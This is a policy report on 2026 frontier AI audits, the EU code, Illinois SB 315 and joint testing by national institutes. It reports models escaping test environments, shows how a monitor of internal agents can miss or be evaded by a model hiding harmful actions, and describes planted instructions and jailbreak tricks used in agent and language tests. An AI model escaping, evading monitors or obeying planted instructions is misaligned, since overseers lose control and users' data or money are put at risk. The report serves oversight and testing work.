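Until autumn 2026, developers that let outsiders examine them usually did so for one model or one incident at a time. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits each company to working with an outside auditor. While the public pledges of 2023 and 2024 were about testing models, the Accord is about auditing the controls around them, so it also covers models that a company trains and uses but has not released.

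The signatories are Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Meta and Nvidia were not among the five companies with CAISI testing agreements, so the Accord could bring outside scrutiny to developers that those agreements do not cover. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the others agreed on the text (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). No developer from outside the United States signed.

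### What the companies agreed to

The Accord is one page long, plus a page of signatures. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes much of its wording. A company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. The text mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It adds that models should not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
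2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

The clause on hacking came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which their models got out of a test environment, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and the text leaves open the possibility of turning the four steps into law "over time".

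Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came up with the Accord and circulated the draft. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a state dinner for the Chinese president the week before. Two people who spoke to Politico said Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and administration officials helped shape the text before the lunch. The companies therefore largely wrote their own commitments, which may be why the Accord leaves them so much to decide.

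### Who could enforce it

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements and sets no penalty for a company that ignores it. On the day of the signing, he said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

The nearest thing to an enforcer is the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force began work in October by telling AI companies to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The Accord contains no sanction that the Force could apply, but the administration has other ways to put pressure on a company,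 such as the export controls it used against Anthropic in June. Nobody knows whether it would use such measures over a missing audit.

The signatories also have political ties to the administration that oversees them. Greg Brockman, who signed for OpenAI, and his wife together gave $25 million to a Trump-aligned political committee in 2025. The donation is a reason to want someone besides the Force to check the audits, though it doesn't show that the Force will be lenient with OpenAI.

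A promise to hire an auditor by a certain date should also be easier for the Federal Trade Commission to enforce than the vaguer promises in companies' own policies. However, a company could keep the promise by commissioning an audit that checks very little.

### The deadlines of December 2026

The Accord contained no dates. On 3 December the Force met representatives of the six companies, and the White House published five deadlines that evening. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on the board committee is softer, because the White House said that the companies "will aim to" have the committee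 meet by 31 January to review compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

These deadlines allow a company to hire its auditor a month before it has the minimum standards, so the auditor may have little to audit against at first. The board committee could then hold its first meeting before the auditor has found anything, and the deadlines set no date for the auditor to finish.

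The deadlines also don't specify which auditors the companies will hire, and the choice could matter a great deal. METR takes no money from AI companies, so a company could work with it but could hardly hire it in the usual sense. The consultancy Accenture set up its evaluation practice with Anthropic, one of the companies that now need an auditor. The Accord requires an "independent" auditor but doesn't define the word, so a company could argue that either arrangement qualifies.

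### What a serious audit would contain

Brundage and colleagues, who published their proposal for frontier AI auditing eight months before the Accord, cover most of what it leaves open.

| Question | The Accord and its deadlines | What Brundage and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| What must the auditor know? | Not specified | AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, with accreditation for auditors |
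| What does independence mean? | Not defined | Auditors disclose financial ties and are free from commercial and political influence |
| What does the audit cover? | Whether the company's controls operate as intended | Misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI |
| What can the auditor see? | Not specified | Model internals, training processes, records of computing use, governance records, and staff in interviews |
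| When does it happen? | Company hires an auditor by 31 December; no date to finish | Regular deep reviews, extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and automated monitoring |
| Who sees the results? | A board committee; no duty to publish | The board and executives in full, sometimes regulators, and the public in summary or redacted form |

The Accord's most important gap is that auditors have to establish only whether controls are "operating as intended", not whether the intended controls are adequate. An auditor working strictly to that wording could confirm that a company monitors 10% of its agents' work, as planned, without asking whether 10% is enough, which is the kind of question METR asked at Anthropic.

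The narrow question has the advantage of a factual answer, whereas experts still disagree about how much monitoring is enough. But Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to judge the company's practices against its published policies, the law and industry best practice. Auditors would be free to choose their own measures instead of confirming the ones the company selected. The minimum standards due in January could give auditors something firmer to work with, though these are "internal" standards, so the companies will presumably write them.

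It is also unclear who would notice a bad audit. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. The non-profit could revoke a careless auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of the non-profit's standards. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that governments require the AI companies they buy from to be audited. The administration could do this for its own contracts, so a company that skipped its audit would lose that business.

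### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they justify, using AI Assurance Levels from AAL-1 to AAL-4. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust and examines more of the company. The Accord doesn't set a level, and two honest audits of the same claim can reach very different results.

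Suppose Heron's developer uses AI agents to write code and run experiments internally. The developer claims that a second AI model monitors these agents and catches 95% of seriously harmful actions, such as copying passwords or switching off a security system.

AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the starting point for frontier AI generally. At this level, the auditor might read the developer's description of the monitor and then test it by planting 200 harmful actions in a sealed-off copy of the system. If the monitor flags 190 of them, the auditor can be fairly confident that it catches about 95% of actions like these, give or take three percentage points. But the auditor has taken the developer's word that all of its agents go through the monitor, so the audit would miss a whole team running unmonitored agents.

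AAL-2 is the recommended near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. At this level, auditors get more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company. At Heron's developer, the auditors compare the monitor's logs with the records of computing use. They find that the agents ran 1,000,000 sessions last month, but the logs contain only 800,000. The rest came from a research team that had turned the monitor off because it slowed down their experiments. If harmful actions are equally common in both groups, the monitor catches 95% of those in the logged 80% of sessions, or 76% of the total.

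The AAL-2 auditor then interviews the security staff and learns that they have time to read only one alert in four. If they choose alerts at random, they learn of 19% of the harmful actions. The developer's figure of 95% was accurate, but anyone who relied on it would have been badly misled. METR's trial at Anthropic showed that the gap in the logs is realistic.

This audit could still miss a cover-up, because the developer supplied both the logs and the computing records. If an employee had deleted the research team's sessions from both, the two totals would have matched.

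An AAL-3 auditor would assume even less and examine all of the company's systems, processes and risks. They might extract the records themselves, check them against backups, and trace who allowed the research team to turn off the monitor. This would probably expose an employee who had deleted a few files, but it might not expose a plan by senior managers to run agents on unrecorded computers.

The auditor would need to reach AAL-4 to rule out significant deception by the company. At Heron's developer, the auditor would need to know how much computing power the company has and what it is running, without relying on the company for either. Tamper-proof meters in its data centres might provide this information. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 was feasible yet, and they called for research and trial audits to make them feasible.

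Even AAL-4 deals with deception by the company, not by the model. If Heron learned to disguise harmful actions better than the auditor disguised the 200 it planted, the 95% would be too high, and honest records would not reveal the error. Audits, like tests, go out of date, sometimes within days. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each audit to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse when one stops being true. If Heron's developer gave its agents a new tool in February, the January result might no longer apply.

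Any of these audits would fit the Accord's wording. Even the research team's missing sessions might not count as a failure if the developer had approved the exemption, because the monitor would be working as intended. Given the short deadlines, the first audits will probably be closer to AAL-1 than AAL-2, though a company that already gives outsiders deep access could do better.

### The arguments for and against the Accord

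On the day of the signing, the vice president said that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed but was more cautious. He stressed to reporters that the Accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), and said that how to address the technology's risks was "still under discussion". Zuckerberg also called the Accord "a start", but he was defending it as something the whole industry could agree on.

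Outside the industry, Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the Accord tried to balance regulation with room to innovate, including innovation that makes models safer. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was also fairly positive. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

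Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, objected to putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents, and warned that the consequences would grow as models improve. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken shortly before the signing, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society.

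Critics can also question how much the Accord adds. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking some of these steps in some form, or had committed to them. METR's trial inside Anthropic, for example, was closer to a serious audit than anything the Accord strictly requires. The Accord probably makes more difference at Meta and Nvidia, if they hire capable auditors and give them real access.

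Pascal is right that a voluntary audit does nothing about the race between developers, and a company under pressure can still release a model before the audit is finished. The legally required audit he prefers is achievable, since Illinois already requires one. But a federal law could take years, and auditors who start work in January could learn which records to ask for and which claims are hard to check. That experience would help whoever writes the law. The danger is that Congress simply copies the Accord. Every developer would then have to hire an auditor, but the auditor would only have to confirm that the company's controls did what the company intended.

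## Where outside evaluation became a legal duty: the EU and Illinois

By the time six companies signed the Accord, two governments had given outside evaluation some legal force. A European Union code of practice requires the developers who sign it to have independent evaluators test their most advanced models before release. The European Commission has been able to enforce the law behind the code since 2 August 2026. A 2026 Illinois law requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028.

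### A voluntary code with a binding law behind it

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced models, which it calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The duties have applied since August 2025 and cover American and Chinese companies that offer such models in the EU.

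The requirement to use outside testers comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, and is not explicit in the Act itself. Signing the code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, while a company that doesn't sign has to show it in some other way. A developer that refuses to sign therefore avoids the code's specific rules on outside evaluators but still has to satisfy the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these duties. Even for a company that signs, following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

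In April 2026 the Commission listed 28 signatories to the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on outside evaluators. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list. Mistral missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework, but as a signatory it now has to write one and give the AI Office an unredacted copy if one of its models counts as a systemic risk.

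### When a developer needs outside evaluators

Before putting a model on the EU market, a signatory must assess each systemic risk it identifies. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a full copy of the rules, lists four risks that every signatory must consider: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale hacking; and harmful manipulation of people. For each risk, outsiders with expertise in the subject and in testing models must run evaluations in addition to the company's own. They must also protect the company's secrets. At Seoul, companies had said only that they should consider outside results "as appropriate".

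The first of two exceptions lets a developer skip outside tests for a model that is about as safe as an older one, or safer. The older model must have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the code came out. If Heron has passed that assessment, its developer could release a smaller version, Heron Mini, without outside tests. Mini could score at most slightly higher than Heron on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, and the developer must know of nothing else that would materially increase the risk. The exception applies to one risk at a time, so the developer might skip outside tests of Mini for biology but still need them for hacking.

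The speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, calls this clause "pretty broad ranging". The clause makes sense for a smaller copy of a tested model, but it is harder to defend when the older model predates the code, because outsiders may never have tested the older model either.

The other exception applies when a developer starts looking for a qualified evaluator early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't appoint one. The developer can then release the model without outside tests, as long as it allows for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. With so few evaluators, this could happen fairly often, and the AI Office may struggle to tell a real shortage from a half-hearted search.

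The requirement also applies only if a model is released in the EU, so it generally wouldn't cover one that a company uses only internally or offers only in the United States, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.

### The access that evaluators get

Evaluators are entitled to adequate access, which can include the model's internal activity, its chain of thought and a version of it with as few safeguards as possible. They should also get relevant information about training data and past tests, enough computing power to repeat their runs, and help from engineers with bugs that might lower the model's score. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions or the model's answers without permission, which helps keep private tests confidential.

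Much of this depends on the word "appropriate", and Charnock and colleagues point out that the code does not specify what it means in practice. They match their three levels of access to the three standards the code allows, which are best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods.

The code gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time, not as a fixed minimum. In September 2025, before the AI Office had its enforcement powers, Anthropic gave Apollo and UK AISI less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This did not necessarily break the code, but it was so far short of 20 business days that the AI Office would have good reason to ask about it today.

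A separate rule applies after release and could bring in more evaluators. Developers must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow conditions such as not disrupting the service. The exception for similarly safe models also applies to this rule.

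The rule also limits how long a developer can delay a report. Contract terms like OpenAI's would let Heron's developer block a report on the version without safeguards. Under the code, the developer could delay publication for 30 business days (about six weeks), and longer only in exceptional cases, such as when publishing the result would materially increase the danger.

### What the AI Office receives and what it can do

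By the time a signatory releases a model, it must give the AI Office a report. The report must contain all test results relevant to the risks, with at least five random examples from each evaluation, and describe the access that outside evaluators had. It must also state whether their findings influenced the decision to release. The developer attaches the evaluators' own reports if confidentiality agreements allow. If no outsider tested the model, the developer must justify that.

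A developer acting in good faith can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. It can redact only what national security law requires, though that could cover a lot if the US government has tested the model in secret. The code doesn't require the developer to wait for approval, so the developer can deliver the report and launch the model on the same day.

The AI Office's powers to act on these reports took effect on 2 August 2026. The office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require access to do so, order a company to correct problems, and impose fines (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). Neither CAISI nor UK AISI has a comparable right to access a model. The fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and the office can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU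 can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the AI Act, did not postpone any of this. It delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category in the Act, to December 2027 and August 2028.

It is less certain whether the office can use its powers well. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. In 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 people in the office's AI safety unit. They cited UK AISI as a model because it paid well, hired quickly and sent recruiters to California. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, and urged the office to be more active. On 24 August the office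 sent developers its first formal requests for information. Each was titled "Simple request for information", but *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) describes them as less simple than the title suggests.

### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois was the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way, after California and New York, and the first to require independent audits. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, when the largest developers must file a statement of their ownership and contacts. The duties involving outsiders start a year later, so no company has yet had to be audited under the law.

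These duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it. The law firm Cooley's (2026) summary lists the use of third-party evaluators among the framework's requirements, but the text from the Illinois General Assembly requires only that the framework describe how the developer "approaches" using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. A developer could probably comply by writing that it uses outside testers when it considers them useful. Developers must also publish a summary of how far outsiders took part in assessing each new model.

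The audit is a firmer obligation. Every year the developer has to hire an independent auditor to check whether it has complied with these requirements, including its own framework. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules are much clearer than the Accord, which doesn't define "independent", but they don't settle whether Accenture could audit Anthropic, its partner in an evaluation practice. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted ones, but the developer can make auditors read them on its premises and forbid them to take notes.

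If Heron's developer promises in its framework to give outsiders 20 business days with every new flagship model, then gives them six, the auditor must describe the deviation and the reason for it. But if the framework promises only testing "as appropriate", six days might not count as a deviation. Auditors do not have to test the model themselves or judge whether the company's danger thresholds are sensible. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

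Even the state receives a redacted report. The developer can remove trade secrets and material that affects cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but not findings that are merely embarrassing. It has to explain the redactions as far as it safely can.

According to Latham & Watkins (2026), only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and penalties are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These are small amounts for such companies. By comparison, the EU could fine a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue up to $600 million.

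The law could also change before the first audit. President Trump warned states in December 2025 not to regulate AI, according to Levy's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Pritzker argued that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation" and that they had refused to, the Daily Herald reported. Levi and colleagues warn of a patchwork of state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) suggests this may be less of a problem, because the three states use much the same definitions and thresholds.

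SB 315 lets Illinois designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as equivalent, and developers can then follow that instead. To qualify, the federal document must require independent audits at least as strict as Illinois's. The Accord would probably not qualify in its current form, because it barely defines the audit.

### How the rules would have changed earlier cases

The main argument for compulsory testing is that companies find it hard to keep burdensome promises when their competitors have made none. If Heron's developer gives outsiders four weeks and a rival skips outside testing, the rival reaches customers a month earlier. Heron's developer will be tempted to allow only one week next time. A law that covers both companies removes the rival's advantage.

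Earlier lapses give some idea of how much the new rules would help.

| Earlier case | Under the EU code | Under Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Google gave UK AISI Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release | Google would have needed outside tests before release unless an exception applied, but could have chosen another evaluator | No breach unless Google's framework promised earlier testing |
| xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, without explanation | xAI could not drop outside testing by rewriting its own framework | xAI could drop it, but would have to publish a justification within 30 days |
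| The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from UK AISI | No right for the British institute | No right for the British institute |

The EU code would have helped most with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google would have had to give the AI Office a full report within 15 business days, whatever it told the public. It could still have argued that its "experimental" release did not count as putting the model on the market, but it would not have decided that alone.

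Neither set of rules can stop a developer's own government from blocking a foreign evaluator's access. If Washington prohibited a company from sharing a model, the AI Office would face the same obstacle as a British regulator enforcing a testing law.

### The case against compulsory testing

In a BBC interview on 6 December 2026, the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring frontier AI testing. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he argued that companies in the United States and China build most frontier models, so a British law would do little to restrain them. Britain could also lose access to their technology, and would then lack the tools it needs to deal with the risks. The government would rather seek international agreement on safeguards.

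A day earlier, Blaise Metreweli, head of the British intelligence service MI6, had called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release. She compared such access with safety assessment in aviation and pharmaceuticals, and wanted it to include models with downloadable weights. She contrasted the £80 million a year that Britain's institute receives with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion. Several national leaders also called in 2026 for mandatory testing.

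Reynolds is right that losing access would be harmful, as British hospitals found when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June. It's less clear that a testing law would lead to such a loss. Most of the large American developers signed the EU code, though the EU is a far bigger market than Britain and so harder to abandon. Britain could lower the risk by requiring no more than the EU does, since developers that already comply there would have little extra work. Reynolds's warning applies better to a law that slows development than to the access Metreweli proposed.

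Another objection is that the tests are too immature to put into law. Methods change within months, so a legal limit, such as 40 of the 100 practice break-ins, could soon be out of date. While the EU was drafting its code, industry critics similarly objected that the code's demands for outside access went far beyond norms that were still developing.

The EU code names few particular tests. It requires methods that are at least state of the art, and its lead drafters recommended a review about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Illinois relies on "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which hardly exist yet for frontier AI, although auditors have until 2028 to develop some. This flexibility gives developers more room to argue that very little testing is enough. A law can set some terms, such as the number of days an evaluator gets and the right to publish,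 without tying evaluators to today's methods, and the EU code has gone further than Illinois on both.

Requiring evaluation by law might also make companies less open. Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. Anthropic wrote down its known weaknesses for government testers, and a company that expects a fine may be less willing to do that. Illinois exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers from public-records requests, but the exemption alone would not stop a court from demanding them.

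### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for legislation that would go further than either the EU's or Illinois's. He proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. He would also let the government block training runs that it considers too risky. He suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause.

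The waiting period would address a weakness in both existing systems. The EU's rule on outside testing generally applies only when a company is about to release a model in the EU. Illinois requires companies to submit summaries of their own assessments of internal use to the state, normally every three months, but it doesn't require outsiders to test a model before staff start using it. A wait of 60 to 90 days would allow a longer evaluation than the EU's 20 business days, and the evaluation would happen when the model first becomes useful for building its successor.

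Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had praised the Accord, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. A large developer can pay for auditors and lawyers, and withstand a two-month delay, more easily than a small rival can, so strict rules might protect its position. Anthropic could also gain if legislators copied the practices it already follows.

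Exempting small companies, as Illinois does with its revenue threshold, partly answers this objection. Amodei's waiting period would also fall most heavily on the developers with the strongest models, including Anthropic. The objection applies at least as well to the Accord, which the companies largely wrote. Capture is a more serious danger in the details of a law, especially if developers write the test standards or decide who qualifies as an independent evaluator.

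## Joint testing by national institutes and the declarations of 2026

The EU and Illinois can impose duties on developers that do business there. Most governments have neither such a law nor a domestic frontier developer they could ask for access to its models. Nine countries and the EU have pooled some of their expertise in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members have run three joint testing exercises. In autumn 2026, national leaders signed two declarations on outside testing, and several frontier developers signed one of them.

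### A forum without rights of access

The Network grew out of a statement of intent that governments signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Germany and Italy signed it but did not become founding members, while Kenya, which had not signed, did, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The institutes launched the Network in San Francisco that November. The United States was its first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024).

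The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as it was then called, described itself in its mission statement as "a forum" for technical experts. Its members "plan" to work together on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of other countries. They may run joint exercises and share results from their own tests "as appropriate". The statement does not mention access to models. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model, but that power comes from the AI Act rather than the Network, and the other members do not have it. Membership therefore gives Kenya's testers methods and colleagues, but not access to models before release.

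The members changed the Network's name in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to "evolving priorities". The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names.

In February 2026, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) explained that CAISI takes part to promote technical practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it would continue to advocate for American interests in the Network. These aims are reasonable for a government agency, but they make it hard to imagine the United States using the Network to get other countries early access to American models. The Network still had the same ten members when it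 met in Seoul in July 2026.

### The three exercises

The institutes designed the exercises mainly to compare testing methods. They did not intend the scores as verdicts on the models.

| Exercise | Who ran or led it | Models | Subjects | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages | Scores on the mathematics test differed by more than five points before debugging |
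| Languages, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan and UK | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages; hacking | Acceptable answers averaged 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other |
| Agents, July 2025 | Singapore and UK, with seven other members | Two anonymous models for fraud and data leaks; two anonymous open models for hacking | Fraud and leaks of private data in nine languages; hacking | Safe behaviour averaged about 46% for one model and 23% for the other |

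The United States helped analyze the hacking tests in February 2025 but was not among the nine participants in the agent exercise.

For the language exercise, native speakers helped prepare prompts in languages ranging from French to Telugu. Some prompts asked for help with crime, copyright violations or invasions of privacy. Others tried to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards generally worked slightly less well in other languages than in English. The tricks were the most effective at getting past them. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the two models handled only about half of the tricks acceptably.

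On privacy, however, English trailed the best other language by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. This is a good argument for involving more countries in testing, because an evaluator working only in English could not see either pattern.

In the agent exercise, the institutes gave two models simulated tools and 156 tasks in each language. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a planted instruction to send someone's private data or money to a stranger. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results than in the language exercise, though the models and topics were different.

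An agent failed a task if it did something harmful, but also if it refused a harmless task or could not get the tools to work. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in such a breakdown. An average score of 23% therefore does not mean that the agent did something harmful in the other 77% of cases. There were so few tasks that a difference of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks.

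### No sign of an unreleased model

The exercises do not appear to have included any unreleased models. The pilot used an open model from Meta, and the language exercise used open models from Mistral and Google. Both models in the hacking part of the agent exercise were also open.

The only possible exceptions are two closed models in the agent exercise, one that acted as an agent and one that graded the agents' work. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* does not name either model or describe either as unreleased. Seah and colleagues cite the developers' statements about which languages the models support, which suggests that both were already on the market.

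Around the time of the pilot, some members were testing unreleased models outside the Network. The American and British institutes published their joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in the last weeks of 2024. They had access through their own ties with the developers, and joining the Network did not make the other eight members partners in those tests.

### Getting the same result in different laboratories

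One country can rely on another's test of a model only if two competent laboratories would get roughly the same result from the same model. The pilot showed how easily their results can differ. All three institutes gave Llama the same set of school mathematics problems, with eight worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reports a score of 96.4% from the American institute and 89.9% from Singapore's.

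The institutes shared their code and read through the model's answers together. They traced the gap to the limit on how much text the model could write and to how the software extracted the final answer. A model gets no credit if it reaches the limit before giving its answer, or if the software fails to extract a correct one. After the fix, Singapore's score was 96.2%.

The institutes deliberately wrote different instructions for the reading test, which is scored with F1, a measure that gives credit for partly correct answers. The model scored 82.7 at the American institute, which spent extra time on detailed instructions and let the model reason first. With basic instructions, it scored 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in Britain. The gap of more than nine points between the American and British scores is about as large as o1's lead over the best older model on the American hacking challenges.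 Someone comparing one laboratory's score for an old model with another's for a new one could easily mistake the effect of different instructions for progress.

All three figures are valid. The American figure is probably closer to the most the model can do, which is what matters for a dangerous ability, and the other two are closer to what an ordinary user would see.

Grading also caused differences. To save time, the institutes had another AI model grade the answers and then had people check the grades. In the language exercise, the human and AI grades differed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. In one case, a user asked whether a lock of hair from a named man could be used for a DNA test. The tested model explained what the sample would need and recommended talking to a lawyer. The AI grader accepted this answer because it was factual and came with a warning,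 but the human grader rejected it because the model had in effect helped. In the agent exercise, the two AI graders disagreed with people more often, in about 23% and 28% of cases.

A faithful translation can also change what a prompt tests. The Canadian team, which handled Cantonese, judged the answers by the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was supposed to test whether the model would help violate the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016.

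Chance also affects the results. In the hacking part of the agent exercise, the models had ten attempts at each task. On the easier of the two sets of challenges, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but not in others. Two laboratories that each ran every task once could therefore get quite different lists of successes. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so other evaluators can use five attempts as a guide when planning their tests. Doubling the amount of text that the models could use made almost no difference to their scores, though a stronger model might have benefited more.

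Even the published accounts do not entirely agree. According to Seah and colleagues, "Model E" performed worse when the testers raised the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, while "Model F" was hardly affected. UK AISI's summary reverses the two models. The mistake does little harm because both models are anonymous, but it shows why other laboratories need the full report and not just the summary.

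Some of these problems are easy to fix. For the hacking tests of February 2025, the institutes agreed on their prompts in advance and all used Inspect, the British institute's software. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this sped up the review and saved time that the institutes might otherwise have spent reconciling their results.

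The institutes found the fault in the pilot by exchanging code, logs and transcripts, which they could do without anyone's permission because the model was open. Joint testing of an unreleased model would be harder. The developer would probably have to agree to each exchange, and its agreement with one institute might not allow the others to see anything.

### What the Network recommends

By February 2026 the members had agreed on some general principles, which UK AISI set out in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should state what a test is for, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and report how uncertain the results are. The members had not settled how much evaluators should publish, or how strictly a report should follow a template.

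They turned some of this into a guide in July, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which takes a sensible position on the problem from the reading test. Evaluators should always grade different models' answers in the same way. But to find out the most a model can do, they may give each model the instructions that suit it best, because a model's answers to a prompt that suits it badly are weak evidence of its ability.

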